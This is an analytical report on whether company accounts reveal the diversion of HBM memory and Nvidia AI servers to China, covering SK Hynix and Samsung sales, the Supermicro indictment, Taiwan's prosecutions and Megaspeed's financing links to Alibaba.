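The December 2024 control requires a licence to send HBM to China, and it covers Korean-made HBM because its manufacture depends on American technology. The control applies to memory sold as a separate component. Once a packaging plant joins the memory to a processor, the rules for accelerators apply instead.

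Nvidia's H20 contains 96 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, and Nvidia could ship the chip to China without a licence for another four months. HBM was therefore still entering China legally inside finished chips. If an American subsidiary had sold that HBM to Nvidia, SK Hynix would have recorded the sale as American revenue.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year in anticipation of new US controls. In the version on the website of Hit 96.7, a radio station, one source said China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* lists the chip design start-up Haawking as another buyer and reports that Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese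 Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* quotes a source as saying that the quantity and value of the stockpiles were difficult to estimate.

These sources were anonymous, but later evidence supports part of their account. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, as well as an older generation of HBM.

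SK Hynix had suspended sales to Huawei in September 2020, after the United States began requiring a licence to supply Huawei with chips made using American technology. Huawei could have been using old stock or buying through other companies. Either explanation is consistent with SK Hynix's statement, and in both cases Huawei's name would not appear in the company's accounts after 2020. Samsung HBM that reached Huawei would be equally hard to find in Samsung's accounts, because Samsung's chips also depend on American technology, so Huawei would probably have needed an intermediary.

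### How much of the 2024 rise was HBM

If HBM were a large part of Korean memory sales to China, those sales should have risen before December 2024 and fallen afterwards. They did rise in 2024, by 53.9% at Samsung and 53.6% at SK Hynix.

But the two increases are almost identical, although Reuters' sources said Samsung's rivals relied less on China for HBM. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two companies' figures measure different things. Still, it suggests that something affecting both companies caused most of each increase.

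HBM can explain only part of the rise in Samsung's sales to China in 2024, and probably a small part. Those sales rose by about 22.6 trillion won. If China bought the reported 30% of Samsung's HBM all year, Samsung would have had to sell at least 75 trillion won of HBM worldwide for it to account for the whole increase. That would have been two-thirds of Samsung's total chip revenue. SK Hynix, which led the HBM market, sold only 44.7 trillion won of DRAM of every kind that year. Samsung's HBM business also fell short of expectations in the fourth quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump... Samsung Electronics Q4 Semiconductor Operating Profit*.

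SK Hynix's flash memory sales give a good idea of how much ordinary price increases could raise its revenue, because flash contains no HBM. Flash revenue rose 99.7% in 2024, while the company described volume growth as marginal. Nearly all of the increase must have come from higher prices, apart from about 4% due to a weaker won.

SK Hynix doesn't publish a product breakdown for China. If its Chinese sales in 2023 had the same mix as its worldwide sales, 63% came from DRAM and 30% from flash. Flash revenue growing at the worldwide rate would then have added 3.0 trillion won in China, or 55% of the 5.4 trillion won increase. DRAM revenue in China would have needed to grow by about 39% to cover the rest, compared with the 115% it grew worldwide.

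Some of that 115% came from HBM, because selling a larger share of it raises the average price of DRAM even if no individual price changes. HBM costs about five times as much per bit as standard DRAM, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*. If HBM went from 2% to 6% of the bits a company sold, its average DRAM price would rise by 15%. Ordinary memory prices could therefore explain between half and all of the increase in China, depending on how much ordinary DRAM prices rose and what Chinese customers bought.

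Comparison with 2023 also makes 2024 look better than it was. Memory prices were so low in 2023 that SK Hynix's production costs exceeded its revenue, and Samsung's chip business lost about 14.9 trillion won (The Asia Business Daily's *Annual Operating Profit 6.5 Trillion KRW · Revenue 258.9 Trillion KRW*).

TrendForce (2025) cites two further explanations from the Korean and Taiwanese press. The Chinese government was subsidising consumers who traded in old products for new ones, which increased demand for memory. Chinese manufacturers were also stockpiling memory after Donald Trump's election victory because they feared tariffs. In the accounts, stockpiling ordinary memory ahead of tariffs would look the same as stockpiling HBM ahead of an export control.

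### Sales after the control

SK Hynix's Chinese revenue fell after the control, to 2.7 trillion won in the first quarter of 2025. That was 31% below its quarterly average for 2024, while the company's total revenue was 7% above its 2024 average. On its own, this looks like the effect of the control.

There are simpler explanations. Manufacturers that had stocked up before the end of 2024 would have needed less memory in early 2025. The Asia Business Daily, covering Samsung's results, reported that demand for ordinary memory was already weak in late 2024 and that Chinese producers were selling it cheaply. SK Hynix also seems to have had little HBM business in China to lose.

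SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries averaged 5.5 trillion won in quarterly sales over the remaining three quarters of 2025, well above the 2024 level, although the control was still in force. This recovery doesn't mean that the control failed, because a company could lose every HBM customer in China and still report record revenue there if ordinary memory became expensive enough.

Samsung would be the better test because it reportedly sold more HBM to China. But its 2024 figure covers at most four weeks under the control, so it reflects stockpiling rather than the control's effect. Even a later annual figure would have the same problem as SK Hynix's, because changes in ordinary memory prices or phone sales could hide a fall in HBM sales.

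### From a quantity of memory to a limit on accelerators

A count of HBM stacks would be far more informative than revenue. The calculation is short:

Maximum number of accelerators = HBM in GB × share that survives packaging ÷ GB per accelerator

Suppose Chinese companies had stockpiled 4 million 16 GB stacks before the control, a number invented for illustration. At eight stacks (128 GB) per accelerator, about what the Ascend 910C contains, that would be enough memory for 500,000 accelerators if every package worked.

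Some packages fail, and the memory in a failed package is usually lost with it. If 80% work, the limit falls to 400,000, and 800,000 stacks are wasted. An 80% yield is plausible because each package needs eight stacks attached correctly. If each stack has a 97% chance of being attached correctly and nothing else goes wrong, only 78% of packages will work.

The same 64 million GB gives very different limits under other assumptions.

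| Memory per accelerator | All packages work | 80% work | 60% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 96 GB | 667,000 | 533,000 | 400,000 |
| 128 GB | 500,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |

Designing accelerators with less memory lets manufacturers build more of them, but each will usually be less powerful or have to be linked to more chips to run a large model. The limit is therefore on the number of chips, not on computing power.

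Actual production could be well below the limit, because Huawei also needs processors. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the processors in the Ascend 910C samples, and TSMC needs a licence to supply Huawei. If Huawei had enough processors for only 250,000 accelerators, it could make no more than that, even with a memory stockpile big enough for 400,000.

Production could also exceed the limit if the count misses some stacks. Reuters reported in 2024 that Huawei and the Chinese memory maker CXMT were developing HBM2, an older generation. At eight stacks per accelerator and an 80% yield, every additional million stacks of suitable memory, whether Chinese-made or smuggled, would allow another 100,000 accelerators.

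A stockpile also delays the effect of a control. A company that had enough HBM for 400,000 accelerators and built 200,000 a year could maintain that rate for two years even if the control stopped every new delivery.

### Why the limit doesn't apply to diverted Nvidia chips

The calculation works for Huawei because Huawei or its packaging plant has to receive the memory before production. A diverted Nvidia accelerator arrives with its memory already attached. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM in five stacks, so 10,000 smuggled H100s would bring 50,000 stacks into China. None of those stacks would be drawn from the 4 million in the example, and none would appear in the Korean companies' Chinese revenue if their American subsidiaries had sold the memory to Nvidia.

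HBM supply limits how many accelerators Nvidia can supply worldwide, but that limit is in the millions, and diverted chips are a small part of the total. If smugglers sent 50,000 more accelerators to China and 50,000 fewer reached customers elsewhere, SK Hynix and Samsung would sell the same amount of memory to the same customers. Their sales would also be unchanged if a Chinese company rented the accelerators in Malaysia.

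## What Supermicro and other server makers' filings add

Server makers are much closer than memory makers to the end of the sales chain. They know which accelerators are in each machine, give it a serial number and have its delivery address.

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is an American server maker based in San Jose. Its accounts are unusually useful because they sort revenue by where the company ships its products. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to send its servers to China, so readers can compare its published sales with what prosecutors say happened to some of the servers.

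### What a server maker knows about its machines

A chipmaker may deliver thousands of accelerators to a factory without knowing which machines they will go into. The server maker can match the accelerators to a finished system and its customer. It may also hear from the user later, because it offers repairs and support. Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for the year to 30 June 2025, describes warranties of one to three years, a help desk and on-site service. If a server delivered to Bangkok needed a repair in Shenzhen, Supermicro would have good evidence of diversion.

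Server makers can also inspect a customer's premises. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, say company staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Checking serial numbers helps in these inspections only if the machines are real. In the American case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and labeled some with serial numbers.

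A server maker knows less about where its servers end up when it sells through distributors and resellers, because the delivery address it has may be a distributor's warehouse. Supermicro sells to more than 1,000 customers in over 100 countries and has also reached thousands of end users through these channels.

The company's accounts contain only totals for a few large regions, and sometimes for a single country. Serial numbers, repair requests and inspection reports stay in its internal records.

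### Supermicro's sales by region

Supermicro records international sales by the country and region it shipped the products to, according to *Note 4. Revenue*, a note to the company's accounts reproduced on edgar.tools. This is closer to a chip's destination than Nvidia's figures by billing location or headquarters, but it covers only the first delivery. If Supermicro ships a server to Thailand and the customer sends it on to China, the accounts correctly record a sale to Thailand.

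| Year to 30 June, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Asia | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Europe | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 7.1 | 15.0 | 22.0 |

Supermicro's Asia revenue includes sales to China, so deliveries to Shanghai and Tokyo would count toward the same figure. The company lists a country separately only if it accounts for at least 10% of revenue. Only the United States met that threshold in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Thailand also met it in fiscal 2025, with 10.9% of revenue, according to edgar.tools' *Note 15. Segment Reporting*. That is about $2.4 billion, or 44% of Supermicro's sales in Asia.

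Supermicro may already have been selling to Thailand before that year. Its Thai sales could have been almost $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 without reaching 10% of its revenue. The annual report gives sales growth of 85.9% for "Thailand and Japan". If that figure covers the two countries combined, sales to them must have been at least $1.3 billion in fiscal 2024.

Thailand also barely qualified for a separate figure. If its purchases had been $200 million lower, they would have been included only in the Asia line. In fiscal 2026 Supermicro's total sales were about $39 billion, so $2.4 billion would have been far too small to qualify. The company expects sales of $72 billion to $82 billion in fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). At that level of sales, a country could receive $7 billion of servers in a year without being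 named.

Supermicro's sales are irregular from quarter to quarter. The table below uses data from OpenCapital, with sales outside the United States calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter to | United States ($ billion) | Rest of the world ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3.28 | 2.07 | 5.35 |
| September 2024 | 4.24 | 1.70 | 5.94 |
| December 2024 | 3.85 | 1.83 | 5.68 |
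| March 2025 | 2.77 | 1.83 | 4.60 |
| June 2025 | 2.20 | 3.56 | 5.76 |
| September 2025 | 1.83 | 3.19 | 5.02 |
| December 2025 | 10.93 | 1.75 | 12.68 |
| March 2026 | 7.03 | 3.21 | 10.24 |

AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with investors, puts Supermicro's sales in the quarter to September 2026 at $19.9 billion, with 80% from the United States, 11% from Europe and 6% from Asia. Asian sales were therefore about $1.2 billion. A year earlier they were about $2.3 billion, or 46% of a much smaller total, based on the share in Finviz's *SMCI Q1 Earnings Surpass Expectations, Revenues Decline Y/Y*.

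Supermicro may have become more careful about Asian customers after the indictment. It was also short of components and had very large American orders to fill, so it may simply have had fewer servers to sell in Asia. About $2.3 billion of the quarter's revenue came from projects scheduled for earlier periods, which shows that delays can move large sales from one quarter to another.

### Large customers, inventories and export warnings

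No customer accounted for 10% or more of Supermicro's sales in fiscal 2023. One did in fiscal 2024, and four did in fiscal 2025. Supermicro called the four "large datacenter customers" in its *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) but did not name them.

The 10% threshold is more useful for Supermicro than for Nvidia because Supermicro is much smaller. In fiscal 2025 it was $2.2 billion, about the scale of the purchases in the American case. But a large customer is not suspicious in itself, and most of Supermicro's biggest customers are probably ordinary cloud companies.

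Inventories are less informative. Supermicro's inventory grew from $3.9 billion at the end of March 2025 to $4.7 billion at the end of June. As with the memory makers, this figure excludes goods already sold. Unsold servers might remain in inventory because a government order blocked deliveries or because a customer's data centre was not ready.

Supermicro's warnings about export controls are mostly general. Its 2025 annual report says the October 2022 rules affected its products with Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also describes the headquarters test and says the company might need licences for customers in China, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The report discloses a 30% stake in a Chinese joint venture, and Supermicro's share of the venture's loss was only $6.2 million in fiscal 2025. The prosecutors' statement on the alleged scheme does not mention the venture.

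### Dell and the Taiwanese server makers

Dell, another large American server maker, provides less geographic detail than Supermicro. Its annual accounts divide revenue between the United States and all foreign countries combined, so a sudden rise in deliveries to Thailand would not be visible.

Dell is more specific about products than Supermicro, regularly publishing its orders, shipments and unfilled orders for AI servers. In the quarter to 1 August 2025, it received $5.6 billion of new orders and shipped $8.2 billion of servers, leaving $11.7 billion of orders to fill. Supermicro usually gives only the share of its revenue that comes from AI systems, which was about 71% in the quarter to September 2026.

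If Dell's shipments rose sharply just before an export control, its customers might have been trying to get servers early, but shipments also rise when scarce parts arrive or a large data centre opens. Dell's figures would help to date a rush, but not to identify which country the demand came from.

Taiwanese server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, all of which Supermicro lists as competitors, provide the earliest figures. Companies listed in Taiwan must publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the following month, long before American companies publish their quarterly accounts. But the monthly figures cover the whole group, including Foxconn's iPhone revenue, and are not broken down by destination.

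Even a large diversion would be hard to find in these reports. If a server maker with monthly revenue of NT$200 billion, or about $6.3 billion, sold 1,000 servers to a smuggler for $400,000 each, its revenue for the month would rise by about 6%. In May 2025, the Taiwan dollar rose by more than 6% against the US dollar, which would have reduced revenue from American customers by about as much. Revenue can also fall because a customer starts buying its chips directly from Nvidia.

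Monthly revenue helps show when factories began delivering a new generation of servers in large numbers. This can help establish whether a smuggling claim is possible, since nobody can divert thousands of servers before factories have made them.

### The March 2026 indictment

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

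The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro (2026) confirmed the same day that the three defendants were associated with the company, which is not itself a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. Supermicro delivered the servers to the company there, and others then sent them to China without a licence. The prosecutors' statement gives no total value for the servers that reached China, but at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

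The Justice Department's $2.5 billion figure is for Company-1's purchases, though news reports often describe the whole amount as smuggled goods. It is therefore an upper limit on what Company-1 could have diverted from those purchases. The figure covers complete servers, including processors, memory and networking parts, so the accelerators alone would be worth less.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and names Alibaba as one of several final customers. Both identifications come from unnamed sources. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report, and Alibaba denied it.

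The people and companies in the case are in very different legal positions.

| Person or company | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liaw | Has pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang | Charged; a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment |
| Sun | Has pleaded guilty to four counts |
| Supermicro | Not charged |
| OBON and Alibaba | Named by Bloomberg's sources, not by the prosecutors |

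Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea makes it much more likely that some version of the scheme existed. It does not prove Liaw's guilt or the $2.5 billion figure, and no trial has yet ended in a verdict.

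### What a reader could have noticed in 2025

If Bloomberg's sources are right about OBON, Supermicro's accounts contained a clue almost seven months before the indictment. Its annual report of 28 August 2025 showed that Thailand had received more of the company's products than any other country except the United States.

Supermicro's Thai sales of $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025 are similar to Company-1's alleged purchases of $2.5 billion, but the two figures cover different periods. Fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, while the alleged purchases took place at some point between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. If Company-1 spent the same amount each month from January 2024 to August 2025, it spent about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2025, or 63% of Supermicro's Thai sales. The true share could be higher, since prosecutors allege that the scheme became more brazen over time, or lower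 if Company-1 took some deliveries in another country.

Supermicro's Asian sales also look unusual in the quarter to June 2025. They rose by 78% in three months, from about $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion, and made up 42% of the company's revenue, more than US sales did. The $510 million of servers in the indictment would be 21% of that quarter's Asian sales and almost half the increase. But Supermicro recorded revenue when it delivered the servers to Company-1, so some of those sales may belong to the previous quarter.

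At the time, there were good reasons not to read the figures as evidence of smuggling. The jump in Asia's share came partly from a fall in American sales. Supermicro told investors that it had been short of capital and that a large new customer had changed its specifications, which delayed some revenue. Europe was the fastest-growing region that quarter, with sales almost tripling.

Customers also had a lawful reason to hurry. In January 2025, the US government announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, due to apply from mid-May, and honest buyers in Thailand or Japan would have faced the same deadline. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which Liaw, discussing an order for B200s, wrote "Let us run fast before May 13!" He was probably referring to that rule, which the government abandoned just before the deadline.

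Thailand's own AI plans were another possible explanation. OBON had created Siam AI, a cloud business that became an official Nvidia partner, according to Quartz (2026). A large Thai cloud company would probably buy many servers. Chinese companies could also have rented servers that stayed in Thailand.

Sales after the alleged scheme are also hard to interpret. Quartz reports that BIS froze shipments to the buyer within days of one defendant's attempt to influence an audit, and that the freeze was still in force in March 2026. Prosecutors date an audit involving the replica servers to August 2025. If the freeze began around then, the quarter ending in December 2025 was the first full quarter under it.

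Supermicro's sales outside the United States fell 45% in that quarter, from $3.19 billion to $1.75 billion. They returned to $3.21 billion in the next quarter, although the freeze continued. The fall could reflect the loss of a very large customer, but the recovery shows that orders from other customers can change the total by just as much.

The same method could easily have pointed to the wrong country a year earlier. In its discussion of fiscal 2024, Supermicro attributed most of its growth outside the United States to Singapore, Taiwan, South Africa and Germany. It did not list Thailand, although prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Singapore would have been the obvious suspect, especially after the fraud charges there in early 2025.

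The accounts were also late. Supermicro filed its annual report for fiscal 2024 in February 2025, almost eight months after the year ended. It first published the regional shares for the quarter to June 2025 on 5 August, nearly three months after the alleged $510 million of shipments.

A careful reader in August 2025 could therefore have had good reason to ask who was buying so many servers in Thailand. Answering that required customer records and a real inspection of the machines. Nvidia's current country table would not help, because it counts chips sold to Supermicro as American revenue.

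### Taiwan's investigation

Taiwanese authorities were pursuing a separate case involving Supermicro servers. On 28 May 2026, Supermicro (2026) said it had worked with them to prevent the diversion of its systems to China. After searches in Taiwan in June, its chief revenue officer, Matt Thauberger (2026), wrote to customers about the events and called the company's "multi-tier distribution model" a challenge shared by the whole industry.

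In July, authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Keelung prosecutors brought charges on 24 August. AP reports nine defendants, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

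The prosecutors allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators reached China, most of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan. Supermicro described the two defendants from the company as former employees and said their arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. No published information links Nvidia's later review of controlled shipments in Taiwan to the case.

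No reader could have found these servers in Supermicro's accounts. If each cost $500,000, the 74 that allegedly reached China were worth $37 million, less than 1% of Supermicro's revenue in any quarter since mid-2025. Supermicro would also report a server sold to a Taiwanese company and delivered in Taiwan as an Asian sale, just as it would one sent straight to China. The prosecutors could count the servers because they had evidence about individual deliveries.

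### Dismissals and changes at Supermicro

Supermicro's independent directors finished their investigation of the American case in August 2026. The company said it had disciplined, and in some cases dismissed, employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not name them or explain how, if at all, their conduct related to the alleged scheme.

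According to Supermicro (2026), the investigation found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. It also did not find that the company had "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". That wording does not rule out that a customer in a permitted country sent servers to China, as the prosecutors allege.

The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers. An earlier investigation is a reason for some caution about the result. In 2024 Supermicro reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the controls or knew of any diversion, but Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way by then.

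The directors also found no evidence that diversion made the company's past accounts unreliable. That could be correct even if every allegation is true, because Supermicro did sell the servers, and if it shipped them to Southeast Asia, it assigned the revenue to the right region.

The board adopted all the recommendations for improving export compliance, and the company has carried out some of them. Supermicro has not published the full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now inspects customers differently or checks where servers are running after delivery. Government inquiries continue. A federal grand jury has demanded documents about the defendants, and the SEC has asked for records about customers, including the one in the indictment.

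Supermicro's geographic reporting seems to have become less detailed before the indictment. Stock Analysis' *Super Micro Computer, Inc. (SMCI)* has no figures for Asia or Europe after fiscal 2025, and OpenCapital's quarterly table has only the United States and "Other". The company still gives regional percentages on investor calls. A reader using only the tables would have missed the fall in Asian sales to $1.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, because total sales outside the United States rose to about $4 billion.

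## Accounts of distributors, resellers and cloud companies

Supermicro's customers, including distributors, resellers and cloud companies, also keep accounts. These companies are closest to the final user, but many are private, and some of the largest buyers are only a few years old.

### What the last sellers and first users record

A distributor records unsold servers as inventory, while a cloud company records its servers as fixed assets, or property it will use for years, and spreads their cost over those years as depreciation. Other lines in the accounts can show who paid for the servers.

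| Line in the accounts | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and unpaid bills | How much the company bought | Usually the product and the supplier |
| Prepayments | Money paid for goods or services not yet received | Whether delivery follows |
| Inventory | Goods held for sale on the closing date | Anything already sold |
| Fixed assets | The cost of the servers the company owns | Where the servers are |
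| Related parties | Dealings with owners, directors and sister companies | Dealings with partners that have no formal tie |
| Loans and pledged assets | Who financed the purchase | Who uses the machines |
| Rental income | What customers paid for computing power | Usually the customers' names and countries |

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of servers, depreciates them over five years and secretly sends half of them to Shenzhen. If it reported this honestly, it would remove $50 million from fixed assets and record a sale. If it leaves the machines in its accounts, it will record $10 million a year of depreciation on servers it no longer has, and no rental income from them.

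Low rental income for the amount of hardware is therefore a reason to ask questions. But a company whose data centre does not have electricity yet would also have low rental income. The buyer in Shenzhen could also pay under a contract labelled as cloud rental, which would make the accounts look normal.

### Which of these records are public

Listed companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and mainland China publish audited annual accounts. Those in Malaysia and mainland China also report every quarter, while Hong Kong and usually Singapore require only half-yearly reports. The rules for private companies vary much more between these places.

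| Place | Private company's accounts | Owners and directors | Lenders' claims on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Available for a fee, with exemptions | Public | Public |
| Malaysia | Available for a fee, with exemptions | Public | Public |
| Hong Kong | Not filed with the register | Public | Public |
| Mainland China | The company can keep its revenue and profit private | Public | In a separate central bank register |

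In Singapore and Malaysia, the main exemption from making accounts public is for companies with no more than 20 shareholders, none of which is a company. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, and its Malaysian subsidiary each belong to another company, so neither qualifies. If the same business had been in Hong Kong, its accounts would probably have stayed private.

Company registers list legal owners, who may hold shares on someone else's behalf. Singapore and Hong Kong make most companies record who really controls them, but only the authorities can see those records.

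### Megaspeed's owners

Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, describes Megaspeed's history. The company began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023, when a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. The register lists Tan Yong Pong as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

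Megaspeed also joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023, after telling Nvidia that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was an anchor customer. That comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026).

Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed, saying it had "no China shareholders". This is consistent with the register, but it covers only share ownership, and very little of Megaspeed's money came from shareholders.

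### The deposits and Alibaba

Culper Research, a short seller, drew attention to Megaspeed's accounts in May 2026. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a reason to make Nvidia look bad, but it relied partly on filings that anyone can buy. According to Culper's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later.

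Almost all of the new money was $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits received", with no source given in the accounts. Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed the parent company the same amount. These must be the parent's own figures, because accounts for the whole group would cancel debts between its companies. The servers are therefore missing from this balance sheet and would appear in the subsidiaries' accounts.

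Megaspeed's main subsidiary is Speedmatrix, in Malaysia. Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* reports that at the end of 2024 Speedmatrix owed Megaspeed 7.9 billion ringgit (about $1.8 billion at the time) and had added 8.5 billion ringgit (about $1.9 billion) of fixed assets that year, nearly all of them servers. Megaspeed had thus passed on about 60% of the deposits to Speedmatrix, which spent roughly that amount on servers.

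The register of lenders' claims contains a clue to who paid the deposits. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba. Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

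Apex's accounts show that at the end of March 2025 it had made over $4.1 billion of prepayments and owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans, according to Culper. Apex also paid other companies in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), so the prepayments were not all for Megaspeed.

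Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed make the link much firmer. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two entries from March 2025 for deposits or orders by Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and one of $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. Four months later Megaspeed ordered newer Nvidia systems for about $3.2 million each, so the deposits could have covered the full price of the hardware. The March 2025 entries are too late to be the deposits in the 2024 accounts, but they show Apex financing Megaspeed on the same scale.

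Apex paid by the month, as an ordinary renter would, under agreements worth $14 million to $16 million a month in late 2024, but it also seems to have provided the money for the machines. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* explains that buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf could break US law even when renting them to one did not. A large deposit with a claim on the equipment could fit either arrangement, and the contracts would show which it was more clearly than the accounts do.

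### The chips that arrived after Nvidia's block

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Bloomberg later found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The internal records very probably show where those chips came from. In July 2025, a month after the ban, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 "computing modules" for $804 million from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with Chinese owners. At that price, each module must be a full rack, which holds 72 chips, so the order was for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November imports had the same price per chip and make up 98% of the order.

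The records also list an agreement, among those with Apex, to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by 28 February 2026 for $1.1 billion. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. A GB300 chip performs about 2.5 petaflops in the 16-bit calculations common in AI training:

249 racks × 72 chips × 2.5 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

The match is exact, so the order, the imports and the agreement almost certainly concern the same batch of chips, which Megaspeed bought through Aivres to supply Alibaba with computing power. This would be remote access if the racks stayed in Southeast Asia, but none of the three records shows whether they did.

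The match also shows the limits of a chipmaker's ban. Nvidia can stop its own sales to Megaspeed, but Aivres sells servers under its own contracts. Nvidia has since told Reuters that it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company.

### Why the totals conflict

The $13.3 billion total for Megaspeed's deals comes from 110 entries in the same internal records. It includes deposits, loans, changes to earlier contracts and data centre leases as well as Nvidia hardware, though news reports often describe it all as Nvidia hardware. One Malaysian lease is worth $897 million.

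The total also counts some machines more than once. The GB300 batch appears three times, as an $804 million order, a $136 million order for components and a $1.1 billion agreement with Apex. Another order, for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, cost $547 million, and Apex's entries include a $445 million agreement for the same number of modules. Together the two batches add about $3.0 billion to the total, although the hardware cost about half that.

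Customs data are a better measure of purchases. Bloomberg put imports into Malaysia and Indonesia from 2023 to November 2025 at a minimum of $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the newer Blackwell generation. Thairath and Crypto News Navigator both carry these findings. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

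Culper also arrived at $4.6 billion, but the match is a coincidence. Its figure covers only Speedmatrix, from December 2024 to January 2026, and $4.0 billion of it came from Aivres.

| Amount | What it counts | Period | Does it show chips in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.3 billion | Internal entries for purchases, deposits, leases and loans | 2024 and 2025 | No |
| $4.6–4.8 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's group acquired, mainly from customs data | 2023 to November 2025 | No |
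| $4.6 billion | Speedmatrix's imports, as counted by Culper | December 2024 to January 2026 | No |
| Nearly $2 billion | Speedmatrix's imports, as counted by The New York Times | June 2024 to June 2025 | No |
| $787 million | GB300 chips | November 2025 | No |
| At least $7.5 billion | Chips that moved to China, according to The Information | Not comparable with the others | Yes |

The customs figures are probably too low. Speedmatrix started operations in August 2024 and added about $1.9 billion of servers by the end of that year, nearly as much as The New York Times found for the whole year to June 2025. The trade database the Times used therefore probably missed some shipments. If Speedmatrix's 2024 purchases hardly overlap with Culper's figure, the subsidiary could have acquired as much as $6.5 billion of hardware by January 2026.

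Even that is less than the $7.5 billion The Information reported, so Megaspeed's known imports cannot account for the whole amount. The rest would have to come from other buyers, imports that the trade databases missed, or valuing the chips at higher prices, since chips on the Chinese black market can cost much more than their declared import value.

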